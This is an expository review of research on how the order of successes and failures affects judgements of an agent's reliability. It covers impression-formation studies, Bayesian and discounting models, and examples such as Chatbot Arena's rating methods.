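# Primacy and Recency Effects in Judging Reliability from a Sequence of Successes and Failures

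## Track records and the effects of order

People often judge how reliable a person, an informant or a machine is by watching it succeed at some tasks and fail at others, and the order of those successes and failures can affect their judgement. Suppose two agents each attempt twenty tasks of the same kind and succeed at ten. One agent succeeds at eight of the first ten tasks and two of the last ten, and the other does the reverse. Simply counting would give both a success rate of one half, but people who watch such records often do not. Since the late 1960s, psychologists have found some observers who favour the agent that did well early, a primacy effect, and others who favour the one that did well late, a recency effect.

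Whether the two agents deserve the same rating depends on the process that produced the outcomes. Outcomes are *exchangeable* if their joint probability is the same in every order, as with repeated draws from an urn whose contents never change. In that case, only the numbers of successes and failures are informative, and an observer has no reason to rate the two agents differently. Outcomes are not exchangeable when a student is learning or a machine is wearing out. The latest tasks then predict the next one better than the earliest tasks do, so an order effect is not necessarily a mistake.

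A *track record* is the sequence of successes and failures an observer has seen from one agent or source. *Reliability* is the probability that the agent succeeds, or that the source is right, on a given kind of task. In an *improving record*, which many papers call "ascending" or "rising", the successes come mostly late. In a *worsening record* ("descending", "declining" or "falling"), they come mostly early. An *order effect* is a difference in judgement between two records that contain the same outcomes in different orders. In a *primacy effect*, early outcomes have more influence than late ones, so the worsening record earns the better rating. In a *recency effect*, late outcomes have more influence. The *peak-end rule* is a separate hypothesis that people judge a sequence mainly by its most extreme moment and its last.

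Researchers also distinguish a *final judgement*, which the observer makes after seeing the whole record, from a *running judgement*, which the observer revises after each outcome. Many papers call these the "end-of-sequence" and "step-by-step" response modes.

### From adjectives to outcomes

The method of reversing the order while keeping the contents fixed goes back to Asch's (1946) *Forming impressions of personality*. Asch read 34 people six adjectives describing a person: intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn, envious. Another 24 people heard the same list backwards. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second described someone whose difficulties got in the way of any ability. Asch proposed that the first words set the direction of the impression and that listeners interpreted the later words to fit it. On this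 account, they would see "impulsive" as a good quality in someone they already knew to be intelligent, but as a bad one in someone they already knew to be envious.

The psychologist Norman Anderson and colleagues later offered a rival to Asch's explanation, in which the later adjectives keep their meaning but count for less. *Order effects in assessments of sporting ability* (Smith, 2009) presents both explanations. It is hard to decide between them using adjectives, because nobody can say how favourable "critical" is on its own. Successes and failures are easier to work with, because a correct answer is correct whether it comes first or last, and the judgement can be checked against the total. Observers can still explain away a late failure as bad luck or tiredness, but this leaves much less room for reinterpretation than a word like "stubborn" does.

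Asch's result is also a poor guide to the size, or even the direction, of an order effect on track records. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, an online record of replication attempts, lists a 2018 replication by Sullivan that found only a small primacy effect. In *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020), judges watched people behave in a series of situations, and the preregistered analyses showed that the judges' overall impressions were more closely tied to the later situations than to the earlier ones.

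### Five things an experiment can measure

"How do people judge this record?" has at least five answers, depending on what the experimenter asks for.

| Measure | What the observer does | Standard for checking it |
|---|---|---|
| Recalled successes | Says how many tasks the agent got right | The true count |
| Judged ability | Rates the agent's skill or intelligence | None directly; the success rate is a stand-in |
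| Predicted success | Estimates how the agent will do on the next tasks | Later performance, if there is any |
| Stated trust | Reports an attitude towards the agent on a scale | None |
| Reliance | Follows or rejects what the source puts forward | Whether the source was right |

Studies of ability tend to collect the first three together, as Jones and colleagues did in 1968 with observers of a person solving intellectual problems. The last two come mostly from research on automation and AI advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, treat trust as a subjective attitude and reliance as observable behaviour, and point out that either can occur without the other. A user may think highly of a system without ever having assessed its advice, and another may distrust a system but have to use it anyway. Students interviewed in *Do We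 Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), for example, complained of hallucinations and bad mathematics but still turned to AI because nobody else was available at two in the morning. Other researchers measure trust and reliance separately. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users reported their trust after each decision, and the experimenters checked whether they accepted the recommendation on the next one.

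An order effect might show up in ratings but not in reliance because following advice is usually a yes-or-no choice that depends on how good the alternative is. Suppose an observer judges a source with a worsening record to be 65% reliable and one with an improving record to be 55% reliable. If the observer would be right 50% of the time alone, both sources are worth following, so the ten-point difference in judged reliability doesn't affect reliance. If the observer would be right 60% of the time alone, only the source with the worsening record is worth following.

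Differences between the other measures are harder to predict. *Learning about causal relations that change over time* (Rottman and Zhang, 2025) compares them most directly, though it studied a medicine rather than an agent. Its 186 participants saw 24 episodes, each showing whether they had taken a fictitious drug and whether they had suffered a side effect. The drug made no difference in one half of the episodes and raised the probability of the side effect by 0.67 in the other half. Some participants saw the strong half last and others saw it first. Everyone did the task twice, once in a single sitting and once at a rate of one episode a day for 24 days, on a phone. At the end they answered five kinds of question: how strongly the drug affected the side effect, how likely the side effect was the next day with and without the drug, whether they should keep taking it, how strong its effect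 had been on average over all 24 days, and how many episodes of each type they had seen.

In the single sitting, none of the five measures showed a significant order effect. Over 24 days, four of them showed recency. The exception was the prediction about the next day, which is surprising because relying on recent evidence makes the most sense for prediction. Even more surprisingly, the largest effect, about half a standard deviation, was on the question where people were told to average over all the days.

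This pattern is too uncertain to build much on. The effect on predictions (0.23 standard deviations) was not far below the effect on recalled counts (0.33), and when Rottman and Zhang used only the first task each person had done, predictions showed significant recency and recalled counts did not, the reverse of the overall pattern. The difference between the single sitting and the 24 days was also not significant for any measure. The study does show that an experiment with only one measure could easily have come out either way. When asked separately about the beginning and the end, participants could tell that the drug's effect had changed. An observer who has noticed a change and must then give one overall rating has to guess which period the question is about, and that guess may account for part of an order effect.

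### Remembering an outcome and giving it weight

Psychologists also use "primacy" and "recency" to describe memory. People who hear a list of words usually recall the first few and the last few better than the middle, which gives a U-shaped curve when recall is plotted against position. Order effects in memory concern which items a person can recall, whereas order effects in judgement concern which items influence the verdict. The memory effects might plausibly cause the judgement effects.

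The evidence is mostly against that assumption. Dreben, Fiske and Hastie (1979), in *The independence of evaluative and item information*, gave 80 undergraduates four items of information about each of several people. Some students rated the person after every item and others only at the end. In every condition that tested recall, students recalled the first and last items better than the middle ones. The ratings did not follow this pattern. The latest item dominated the running judgements, and the final judgements showed slight primacy. An item's weight in the impression barely correlated with how well students recalled it.

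Rottman and Zhang found a similar mismatch. Each episode came with a distinctive picture, such as a gym or a flower shop, and at the end participants had to say from the picture alone whether they had taken the drug that day and whether they had felt the side effect. In the single sitting, they remembered the first episode much better than those in the middle, and better than the last, yet their overall judgements showed no primacy. This could happen if people keep a running impression and adjust it after each outcome, because they would then not need to recall individual outcomes when asked for a judgement.

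Other evidence suggests that judgement does depend on memory. Sörqvist, Skog and colleagues (2025), in *All's Eco‐Friendly That Ends Eco‐Friendly (If Remembered as Such)*, had people rate the environmental friendliness of short simulated shopping trips. A trip that ended with a green-labelled product got a better rating than one with the same contents that began with it. When participants did another task before the test, the recency effect shrank in both memory and the ratings. This would be expected if people base their ratings on what they can still remember, though a delay might also weaken the two effects separately. Judgement and memory are probably linked in some tasks and not in others, so a recall curve can't replace a measure of how much weight each outcome gets. For example, an observer may remember an agent's first failure vividly and still not hold it against the agent more than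 any other failure.

### Weights, and what two orders can detect

The usual way to put "influence" into numbers is a weighted average, which Smith traces to Anderson's work of the 1960s. Write a success as 1 and a failure as 0, let *x*ᵢ be the outcome of the *i*-th task and *w*ᵢ its weight. The judgement, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

*J* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ, with *w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ = 1.

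If all the weights equal 1/*n*, *J* is the proportion of successes. Weights that decrease from the first outcome to the last give a primacy effect, and weights that increase give a recency effect. The formula does not include the causes of these effects. For example, a late outcome may have a low weight because the observer stopped paying attention or saw it and discounted it.

Most experiments compare one worsening record with its mirror image. Suppose an observer of six tasks has the weights 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25, so that the two ends matter most. With S for success and F for failure:

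| Record | Calculation | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| SSSFFF (worsening) | 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.10 | 0.50 |
| FFFSSS (improving) | 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.25 | 0.50 |
| SSFFFS (failures in the middle) | 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.25 | 0.65 |
| FFSSSF (successes in the middle) | 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.15 | 0.35 |

All four records contain three successes. An experimenter who tried only the first two would report no order effect, although order can move this observer's rating by 0.30. The difference between its ratings of those two records is the total weight of the first half minus the total weight of the second half. A null result therefore shows only that the two halves have equal total weight, which is a much weaker finding than equal weight for every outcome. A positive result is also ambiguous, since a primacy effect may come from the whole first half or from the first outcome alone.

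Uneven weights of this sort are not just an arithmetical possibility. Yoo, Bahg and colleagues (2025), in *People display consistent recency and primacy effects in behavior and neural activity*, fitted a formula with one parameter for each end of the sequence. Before rescaling so that the weights sum to 1, the weight of item *i* out of *s* is

*w*ᵢ = [1 − (1 − *p*^*i*)(1 − *r*^(*s* − *i* + 1))](1 − *η*) + *η*,

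where *p* (primacy) and *r* (recency) lie between 0 and 1 and *η* is a small floor, set at 0.01. The *p* term is largest for the first item and the *r* term for the last. With both at 0.5 and six items, the rescaled weights are about 0.26, 0.14, 0.10, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.26, nearly those of the example. The 38 people in the analysis moved a slider to track the average difference between pairs of pictures, 30 pairs at a time, and earned more for accuracy. For 34 of them the recency parameter was the larger, both when they compared grids of squares and when they compared snack foods.

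Some people give the middle of a sequence the most weight. Keung, Hagen and Wilson (2020), in *A divisive model of evidence accumulation explains uneven weighting of evidence*, played 133 people trains of 20 clicks, each in the left or right ear, and asked which side had more. The best strategy was to weight every click equally, but only 16 people came close to doing so. The largest group, 71 people, gave the middle clicks the most weight, while 41 favored the early clicks and 5 the late ones. Hearing a one-second burst of clicks is very different from watching an agent at work, so these proportions may not carry over. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that weights always rise or always fall over a sequence.

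A third order partly solves the problem. Putting the failures in the middle, as in SSFFFS, directly tests whether the ends outweigh the centre. Many studies use a random order instead. A single shuffled record shown to every observer works like any other third order. But if each observer gets a fresh shuffle with half the outcomes successes, the average judgement is 0.50 whatever the weights are, because each position holds a success half the time. That average is still useful as a baseline, because it should lie midway between the ratings of the worsening record and its mirror image. If it does not, no fixed set of weights by position can describe the judgements.

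Fresh shuffles also let researchers estimate the weight of each position separately, by regressing the judgements on the outcome at each position. Keung and colleagues used this method to find the participants who gave the most weight to the middle of the sequence. The method needs many judgements from each person, and their participants made about 750 each, whereas someone who watches a single agent and rates it at the end supplies one.

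## When the order of successes and failures is evidence

Giving every outcome the same weight is correct only under certain assumptions about the agent and about what the observer got to see. The argument that order should not matter goes like this:

1. The agent had the same reliability on every task.
2. Given that reliability, the outcomes were independent, so a success made the next success neither more nor less likely.
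3. The observer saw all the outcomes.
4. So only the numbers of successes and failures tell the observer anything about the agent's reliability.

The conclusion follows because multiplication gives the same product in any order. If the agent's reliability is θ, a success followed by a failure has probability θ(1 − θ), and a failure followed by a success has probability (1 − θ)θ. A record of *s* successes and *f* failures has probability θ^*s*(1 − θ)^*f* regardless of their order. An observer who doesn't know θ must average this probability over the possible values of θ, but the average is also the same for every order, so the outcomes are exchangeable.

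Exchangeable outcomes need not be independent from the observer's point of view. Suppose the observer initially considers every reliability between 0 and 1 equally likely. The probability that the first outcome is a success is 1/2, but after one success the probability of another is 2/3, because the first suggests that the agent is reliable. Success then failure still has the same probability as failure then success, 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. Conversely, the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that if a sequence could go on forever and is exchangeable throughout, it can always be treated as the output of an agent with a fixed but unknown reliability. An observer who regards order as irrelevant is therefore, in effect, assuming that the agent's reliability doesn't change.

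### Ten successes in twenty tasks

Statisticians call that starting point a uniform prior, and with it Bayes's rule gives a simple formula. After *s* successes and *f* failures, the observer's beliefs about θ follow a beta distribution with parameters *s* + 1 and *f* + 1. The probability of success on the next task is the mean of that distribution,

(*s* + 1) / (*s* + *f* + 2).

In *The Beta Reputation System*, Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed using this formula to rate people who trade online. The uniform prior works like one extra success and one extra failure, so seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10 = 0.80. Ten successes in twenty tasks give 11/22 = 0.50, in any order. A different prior would change the answer but not make it depend on order.

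The estimates along the way do depend on order. If the ten successes come first, the estimate climbs to 11/12, or 0.92, and then falls back to 0.50. If the failures come first, it drops to 0.08 and then rises back to 0.50. Two observers who see these opposite orders and give running judgements should therefore disagree until the last task.

When an observer weights all outcomes equally, each new outcome moves the estimate less because it is a smaller share of a growing total. The first success moves the estimate from 0.50 to 0.67, while the last of the twenty outcomes moves it by only about 0.02. These shrinking steps can be mistaken for a primacy effect, but an observer whose steps don't shrink will show recency.

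Gardiner's *The Commutativity of Evidence* gives an example from the philosophy of disagreement. Anna is 50% confident that the local cinema is showing a certain film. She asks two friends whose judgement she considers as good as her own, and moves halfway to each one's opinion in turn. If the first friend is 10% confident and the second is 90% confident, she ends at 60%. In the reverse order, she ends at 40%. Each new opinion dilutes all the earlier ones, so the last friend's opinion gets half of the total weight. Averaging the three opinions at once would give 50% in either order. An observer who moved a fixed fraction of the way towards 1 after each success, and towards 0 after each failure, would overweight late outcomes for the same reason.

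### The commutativity of evidence

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly discusses the *commutativity of evidence*, a general principle behind the idea that order should not matter. It holds that, so far as reasonable belief depends on a person's total evidence, the order in which they acquired it makes no difference. Kelly uses the principle against a dogmatist who, after forming a belief, dismisses all later evidence against it as misleading. If two equally reliable authorities disagree, the dogmatist will side with whichever one they consulted first, even if they went to that one first because the office was closer.

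Kelly makes the same objection to the milder policy of giving contrary evidence less weight. Suppose an observer forms an opinion from the first ten outcomes and then counts each contrary outcome at half its value. After ten successes followed by ten failures, the observer estimates the agent's reliability at 11/17, or about 0.65. After the reverse order, the estimate is 6/17, or about 0.35. If the agent's reliability was constant, the evidence does not justify this difference.

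Gardiner mentions a possible exception to the principle, in which some evidence affects how later evidence should be interpreted. For example, an observer might learn that the answer key for a test contains mistakes. Someone who learns this at the end can still discount the same marks they would have discounted had they known from the start, provided they remember them. If they have forgotten the marks, they no longer have the same evidence, so this looks more like a problem of memory than an exception to the principle, though there may be better examples.

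Kelly considers a harder case that is closer to what happens with first impressions. People tend to look more closely at evidence that conflicts with what they already believe. An observer who has seen an agent succeed five times may therefore look for an explanation when it fails on the sixth, and realise that the equipment was faulty. An observer who saw the failures first might never have thought about the equipment. Both have seen the same outcomes, but Kelly counts the explanations a person is aware of as part of their evidence in a broad sense. On this view, their total evidence differs, so they can reasonably disagree without violating the principle. Kelly adds that anyone who knows about this tendency should be less confident in the beliefs it favours.

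For track records, however, the most important limit on the principle is that it covers the order in which an observer acquires evidence, not the order in which the events happened. Someone reading a dated list of an agent's results should reach the same conclusion whether they start from the top or the bottom. But successes in March followed by failures in April are different evidence from failures in March followed by successes in April. Someone who watches the tasks live learns of each outcome as it happens, so an experimenter who reverses the order also changes the dates, and with them the evidence. An order effect in such an experiment violates commutativity only if the observer had good reason to think the dates irrelevant.

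### When reliability can change

If an agent's reliability drifts over time, its recent outcomes are better evidence of its current reliability than its older ones. A simple way to allow for this is *geometric discounting*. Before adding each new outcome, the observer multiplies the existing counts of successes and failures by a factor *r* between 0 and 1. The latest outcome then has weight 1, the one before it *r*, the one before that *r*², and so on.

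Take *r* = 0.9 and a record of twenty tasks. The last ten outcomes have a total weight of

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁹ = (1 − 0.9¹⁰) / (1 − 0.9) ≈ 6.51.

The first ten are each ten tasks older, so their total weight is 0.9¹⁰ × 6.51 ≈ 2.27. Leave the uniform prior undiscounted, at one success and one failure. Ten successes followed by ten failures then give

(2.27 + 1) / (2.27 + 6.51 + 2) ≈ 0.30,

and the reverse order gives (6.51 + 1) / 10.78 ≈ 0.70. Two observers could therefore look at the same worsening record and rate the agent at 0.50 and 0.30, and both could be reasoning correctly from different beliefs about whether the agent changes.

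If the agent's reliability is constant, discounting throws away useful evidence. With *r* = 0.9, the weights never add up to more than 10, so even a long record leaves the observer no more certain than someone who has seen ten outcomes. Lower factors discount past outcomes more heavily. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) gives the example of an agent that succeeds five times and then fails once. Plain counting puts the chance of another success at 0.75. A factor of 0.5 puts it just below one half, because the failure slightly outweighs the five earlier successes.

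On the other hand, an observer who only counts successes and failures can be very slow to notice a change. Jøsang and Ismail imagine a trader who receives 25 positive ratings and then 25 negative ones. Without forgetting, the trader's reputation stays above neutral until the last negative rating, but with a forgetting factor of 0.9, it falls below neutral at the seventh.

How much to discount depends on how often the agent changes. Yu and Cohen, in *Sequential effects* (2008), worked out the best predictions for a success rate that stays the same from one trial to the next with probability α and otherwise jumps to a new random value. If *P* is the current prediction and *x* is the latest outcome (1 or 0), the next prediction should be roughly

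½(1 − α) + ⅓α*x* + ⅔α*P*.

This is geometric discounting with a factor of about two-thirds of α, plus a constant term that moves the estimate towards one half. The faster the rate changes, the more quickly the observer should discount older outcomes. The approximation gets worse as α approaches 1, where it is best to count all outcomes equally.

When an agent's reliability changes very rapidly, there is no reason to discount older outcomes. ElSalamouny and colleagues calculated the prediction error for an agent that switches among four states, with success probabilities of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0. When the agent was more likely to leave its state than to stay in it, the best estimate came from weighting the entire history almost equally, because the agent had probably left the state that produced the last few outcomes. Discounting helped only when the agent usually stayed in the same state for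 a while. In Yu and Cohen's formula, the weight on the latest outcome likewise falls towards zero as α does. But their observer already knows the average rate and can rely on it, whereas an observer who has to learn the average needs the whole record.

On the website Chatbot Arena, users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The site originally ranked models with Elo, a chess rating system that updates both players' ratings after every game. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) explains that standard Elo assumes players' performance changes, so recent games should count for more. *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024) reports that the ratings shifted substantially when the site's developers recalculated them from the same matches in reverse order. A fixed version of a language model doesn't learn from its matches as a chess player might, so this sensitivity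 to order was a flaw. LMSYS switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates one constant strength for each competitor from all the matches together. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the site's later ranking software, also uses it. If a company altered a model without changing its name, there would again be a reason to give recent matches more weight.

People may discount old outcomes even when nothing is changing. Yu and Cohen reanalysed an experiment in which people pressed buttons to say whether a letter "o" was small or large. The letters came in random order, but people still responded faster when a letter continued a recent run of repetitions or alternations. This effect was as strong in the second half of the session as in the first, although by then someone who believed in a fixed rate would have seen enough evidence to ignore short runs. The discounting factor that best fitted the data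 was 0.57, which corresponds to believing that the rate has a 23% chance of jumping on each trial. Yu and Cohen suggest that people expect such changes because conditions do change in everyday life.

Responding quickly to letters is very different from forming a considered opinion of someone's reliability, and the recency effect may have another explanation. In *Resource-rational account of sequential effects in human prediction*, people predicted random binary events with a fixed probability, and their predictions also leaned towards recent events. A model in which maintaining precise beliefs takes mental effort reproduced this, because limiting that effort leads to forgetting. A recency effect therefore doesn't prove that the observer believes the underlying probability is changing.

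### Learning, tiredness and sudden change

Geometric discounting suits an agent that changes at unpredictable times. An observer who knows more about how the agent changes can make better estimates, which may be quite different from those that discounting gives. The table shows the estimated chance of success on the next task after ten successes followed by ten failures, and after the reverse.

| What the observer believes | Worsening record | Improving record |
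|---|---|---|
| Reliability is constant | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Reliability may change at any time (factor 0.9) | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Reliability changed for good after the tenth task | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| The next task starts a new session like the last one | 0.92 | 0.08 |

In the third row, the observer ignores the first ten outcomes and applies the beta formula to the rest. This would make sense if a machine broke down halfway, or if a student suddenly understood the method. If the student learns gradually, even an estimate based only on the latest outcomes may be too low. For example, if the student's reliability rises steadily from 0.1 on the first task to 0.9 on the twentieth, the trend predicts about 0.94 on the next, higher than on any task so far.

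The last row covers tiredness, an exception to the usual advice to trust recent evidence. Suppose a translator makes no mistakes in the morning and many in the late afternoon. Today's first page is a better guide to tomorrow's first page than today's last page is. The same goes for a machine that works badly until it has warmed up. In both cases, time of day or time since the last rest matters more than recency.

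An observer doesn't have to know in advance whether an agent's reliability changes, because the record is evidence about that. In the earlier example, an agent succeeds at eight of its first ten tasks and two of its last ten. With a uniform prior, any particular sequence of ten successes and ten failures has a probability of about 1 in 3.9 million if reliability is constant. If reliability switched to a new, unrelated value after the tenth task, a particular sequence with this split has a probability of about 1 in 245,000, roughly 16 times as high. An observer who initially gave such a switch a 5% chance should now give it about 45%. Taking both possibilities into account, the observer should put the agent's chance of succeeding at its next task at 0.39. For an agent with the reverse record, the chance is 0.61.

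For ten straight successes followed by ten straight failures, the ratio is about 32,000 to one. People who see a record like that can reasonably conclude that something changed, unless they had a strong reason to believe otherwise. Records with a milder trend are a fairer test of whether people can ignore order, though even a split of eight and two is some evidence of a change.

### Streaks, hard tasks and missing outcomes

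Outcomes can also depend on each other while the agent's long-run success rate stays the same. A robot that drops a part may jam, and the jam may cause the next five failures. The six failures are then closer to one piece of evidence about the robot's reliability than to six. In the simplest model of such streaks, the chance of success depends only on whether the previous task succeeded. If the process has settled into its long-run pattern, this model makes a record and its reverse equally probable, so both support the same estimate of the long-run rate. They can still support different predictions about the next task, because an agent that has just failed is more likely to fail again.

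When tasks vary in difficulty, an agent can seem to change even if its ability stays constant. If a teacher starts with easy questions and moves on to hard ones, a student of constant ability will tend to do worse over time. Late successes should then count more in the student's favor than early ones, and late failures should count less against the student. Order matters here only as a clue to difficulty. An observer who knows how hard each question was would reach the same conclusion if the results were shuffled. An observer who doesn't know may have to guess from the order whether the student got worse or the questions got harder.

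The assumption that the observer saw everything can fail because the observer stops watching. Suppose someone gives up on any agent that fails its first two tasks. If an agent succeeds ten times and then fails ten times, this person watches all twenty tasks and estimates its reliability at 0.50. If the ten failures come first, the person leaves after two tasks with an estimate of 0.25. The worsening record gets a much better rating, as in a primacy effect, even though the person applied the beta formula correctly to everything they saw.

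Someone else may also select the evidence a person sees. Kelly describes hearing about a man named Leopold from a single informant, who passes on everything bad about him and withholds everything good. The listener can reasonably think badly of Leopold only while unaware of this selection. A buyer who watches a manufacturer's demonstration is in a similar position if the manufacturer has cut the failures, and it would be a mistake to count the successes, whatever their order.

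### "How accurate has it been?" and "Will it be right next time?"

Specifying what the observer has to judge resolves much of the disagreement about whether order should matter. The question "How accurate has the agent been?" is about a finished set of outcomes. If the agent got ten of twenty tasks right, the answer is 50%, whether it was learning, tiring or breaking down. An order effect on this judgment is always an error, though perhaps an understandable one if the observer forgot some outcomes. By this standard, the recency effect that Rottman and Zhang found when they asked about a drug's average effect over all 24 days was an error.

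The total number of successes and failures is not enough to predict whether the next answer will be right, because that also depends on how the past tasks relate to the next one. To call an order effect on this prediction an error, a researcher has to show that the outcomes were exchangeable and that the observers had reason to think so. Drawing the outcomes at random from a fixed list would make them exchangeable, but it gives observers little reason to think so unless they know about it.

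Ratings of ability are harder to classify because "How good is this student?" could refer to the average over the test, the level at the end, or the best the student can do. A student who fails ten problems and then solves ten averaged 50%, finished strongly, and showed an ability to learn. Observers who interpret the question differently should give different ratings, and their beliefs about whether ability can grow will affect which interpretation seems natural.

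### The case for trusting early outcomes

Giving early outcomes more weight is harder to justify than giving late ones more weight. If an agent's reliability drifts unpredictably, its current reliability will usually be closer to its reliability on the last task than on the first. An observer who doesn't know whether or how the agent is changing should therefore, if anything, give recent outcomes more weight. Giving early outcomes more weight requires a specific reason to think that the later ones are less representative.

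Early outcomes are sometimes better evidence of a student's ability than later ones. A student who has already done enough to pass may get bored and stop trying, or the room may become noisy halfway through. Late successes may come from lucky guesses, or from hints that were not available earlier. This argument for primacy is much stronger for judgements of ability than for predictions, because a bored student may well fail the next question too, unless the next task will take place under the original conditions.

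It also matters how the observer arrived at the explanation. Someone who blames boredom for late failures or luck for late successes, with no evidence except that the results contradict a first impression, is discounting whatever disagrees with them, which is what Kelly objects to in the dogmatist. Kelly illustrates the difference with Cebes, a character from Plato, who doubts that the soul is immortal and hears Socrates argue that it is. Cebes would be unreasonable to reject the argument merely because he already believes its conclusion is false. But if his doubts make him examine it more closely and he finds a real flaw, he is entitled to reject it. Likewise, an observer who checks and finds that the room really did become noisy has a good reason to discount the late failures, even if only a favourable first impression prompted the check.

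### The order of events and the order of learning about them

In most experiments on track records, participants see each result as it happens, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of when an outcome occurred from the effect of when the participant learned of it. In ordinary life, people often learn of outcomes in a different order from the one in which they occurred. An employer, for example, may read a candidate's latest job reference first and the oldest one last. The employer's prediction about the candidate should not depend on this reading order, though it may depend heavily on the dates.

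Hartwick's (1981) doctoral dissertation, *Presentation and Chronological Order Effects in Memory and Judgments*, distinguished the order in which people read about events from the order in which the events had supposedly taken place. Participants read 12 episodes describing how a student performed in an English literature course. Either before or after reading, some were told to concentrate on the student's ability and others on the difficulty of the course. They judged the student and took a memory test five minutes later, or two days later in two further conditions.

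Reading order produced primacy effects in how accurately people remembered the episodes, in the direction of their memory errors, and in their ratings of the student's performance and effort. Neither the instructions nor the delay altered these effects. Judgements of ability showed primacy only when people had been thinking about ability while they read, and showed less of it after the longer delay. Hartwick attributed this to a combination of attention and discounting. Chronological order had only a small influence on memory or judgement. Participants initially knew this order and used it to help them recall the episodes, so the small effect was not simply a failure to notice the dates.

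A careful observer would do nearly the opposite if the student might have changed during the course. The small influence of chronology is defensible, since a rating of performance over a whole course should not depend on when the good work came, and participants may have thought of ability as fixed. The primacy effect from reading order is much harder to defend. Changing that order did not change the student's history, so learning, tiredness and harder assignments could not justify a different rating. Memory probably contributed, because participants' recall was related to their judgements, unlike in the experiment by Dreben and colleagues. This suggests that when people read a track record from a file, what they read first can affect their judgement more than when the successes and failures happened.

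## Primacy in judgements of ability

Five experiments by Jones, Rock, Shaver, Goethals and Ward (1968) are the best-known evidence that observers give extra weight to early successes. The researchers had instead expected a person who improved during a test to seem more able than one who got worse.

In the first experiment, as Smith describes it, participants watched someone attempt 30 difficult multiple-choice problems and get 15 right. One group saw a worsening record, with more of the correct answers near the beginning. Another group saw an improving record, and a third saw the correct answers spread randomly. The participants also attempted the problems themselves, and the experimenters rigged the feedback so that each participant appeared to have solved 10. The participants then rated the other person's intelligence, recalled how many problems that person had solved, and predicted how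 the person would do on a second series.

In *Self-schemata and the Primacy Effect* (Nykon, 1983), observers rated people with a worsening record, who succeeded early, as more intelligent, overestimated how well they had done, and expected them to do better on the next set of problems. Observers also judged the worsening record more favourably than the random one, so the effect did not come entirely from their being too harsh on people who started badly.

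Everyone solved 15 problems, so observers who remembered a higher total for the worsening record than for the improving one were mistaken. Observers' predictions are easier to defend if they thought the person who got worse had merely grown tired, but not if they assumed the questions got harder, because then they should have given extra credit to the person who improved.

### What the follow-up experiments ruled out

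Jones and colleagues first suspected that the participants were protecting their self-esteem. A participant who had apparently solved 10 problems and saw someone else quickly get ahead could stop making comparisons by deciding that this person was unusually talented, and might then remember the score in a way that fitted that judgement. Alternatively, the person solving the problems, who was in the room, might have influenced the participants through expressions or gestures that differed between the orders.

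Smith reports that in the second experiment, the experimenters controlled for gestures by filming the person, so every group saw the same expressions and behaviour and only the order of the successes varied. The primacy effect appeared again. A textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes this version, in which observers watched one of two videotapes of a woman taking an intelligence test.

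The next two experiments tested the self-esteem explanation. In the third, some participants believed that the experimenters would make their scores public. This should have strengthened the primacy effect by giving them more to protect, but it made no difference. In the fourth, participants didn't attempt the problems at all, and the effect still appeared. The fourth result is more convincing, since the threat of publicity in the third may have been too weak to matter. Participants in the fourth could still have wondered how they would have done, but they had no disappointing score to explain away.

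The fifth experiment compared men and women and found primacy again. By this point Jones and colleagues considered the effect robust. They concluded that people decide quickly how able someone is, often on poor evidence, and attribute later changes in performance to luck or motivation. In a phrase that Nykon quotes, early information leads to "premature and persistent" attributions. They worried that a coach might drop a player who was just starting to improve, and that a student or worker who developed late might never get the recognition they deserved.

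### Tutors, answer sheets and photographs

The follow-ups changed the details of one procedure. Four later studies, all of which Smith reviews, changed more of it.

Allen and Feldman (1974) studied the same question in teaching. Tutors watched a student answer mathematics questions, and the experimenters controlled how well the student did in each half of the session. The student succeeded in both halves, failed in both, succeeded then failed, or failed then succeeded. Unlike a comparison of two mirror-image records, this design measures the influence of each half separately. Comparing success-success with success-failure shows how much the second half counts, and comparing success-success with failure-success shows how much the first half counts. Early performance had more influence on the tutors' judgements of ability. The tutors also found the student more likeable after a good first half.

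The tutors' descriptions of the session were more surprising than their ratings, because a tutor could have a reason to rate a student highly despite a bad finish, but many tutors were wrong about what had happened. Most of those who saw success followed by failure perceived the student as successful throughout. Many of those who saw failure followed by success reported that the student had done badly in the second half.

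Observers in the earlier experiments could see the person's sex, clothes and looks, and they knew what sort of problems the person was attempting. McAndrew (1981) withheld all of this, leaving participants with little except the outcomes. They marked 30 answers from an imaginary student, with the correct ones concentrated either early or late, and turned the paper over before they could count them. They then estimated how many answers were right, predicted the student's score on another 30 questions, and rated the student's intelligence. All three measures showed primacy. Early successes can therefore influence observers more than later ones even when they can't see the person and know nothing about the questions.

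Benassi (1982) restored one of those cues by attaching a photograph of the person to booklets showing which of 30 multiple-choice questions that person had answered correctly. When the photograph showed a less attractive person, participants rated the person's ability higher if the record worsened than if it improved or was random. When it showed an attractive person, they rated ability highly whatever the order.

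Smith suggests that the attractive photograph brought to mind a stereotype of an intelligent person, which then influenced judgements of the whole record. This would fit the idea of primacy, since the photograph gave an impression before the answers did. But an unattractive photograph should also have created an early, unfavourable impression, and order still mattered there. A more mundane explanation is that ratings of the attractive person were already so high that an early run of successes could not raise them much further.

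Newtson proposed that people control how much information they take in by dividing behaviour into larger or smaller units. Someone watching a person solve a problem might register only that the person got it right, or might separately register the person reading the question, hesitating, crossing something out and choosing the answer. Newtson and Rindner (1979) later encouraged finer division by slowing the film down or by asking observers to concentrate on small units. Observers rated a person's ability higher when the person answered intelligence questions well at first and badly later than when the order was reversed. Newtson and Rindner proposed that observers pay most attention at the start and stop processing new information once they feel they have enough.

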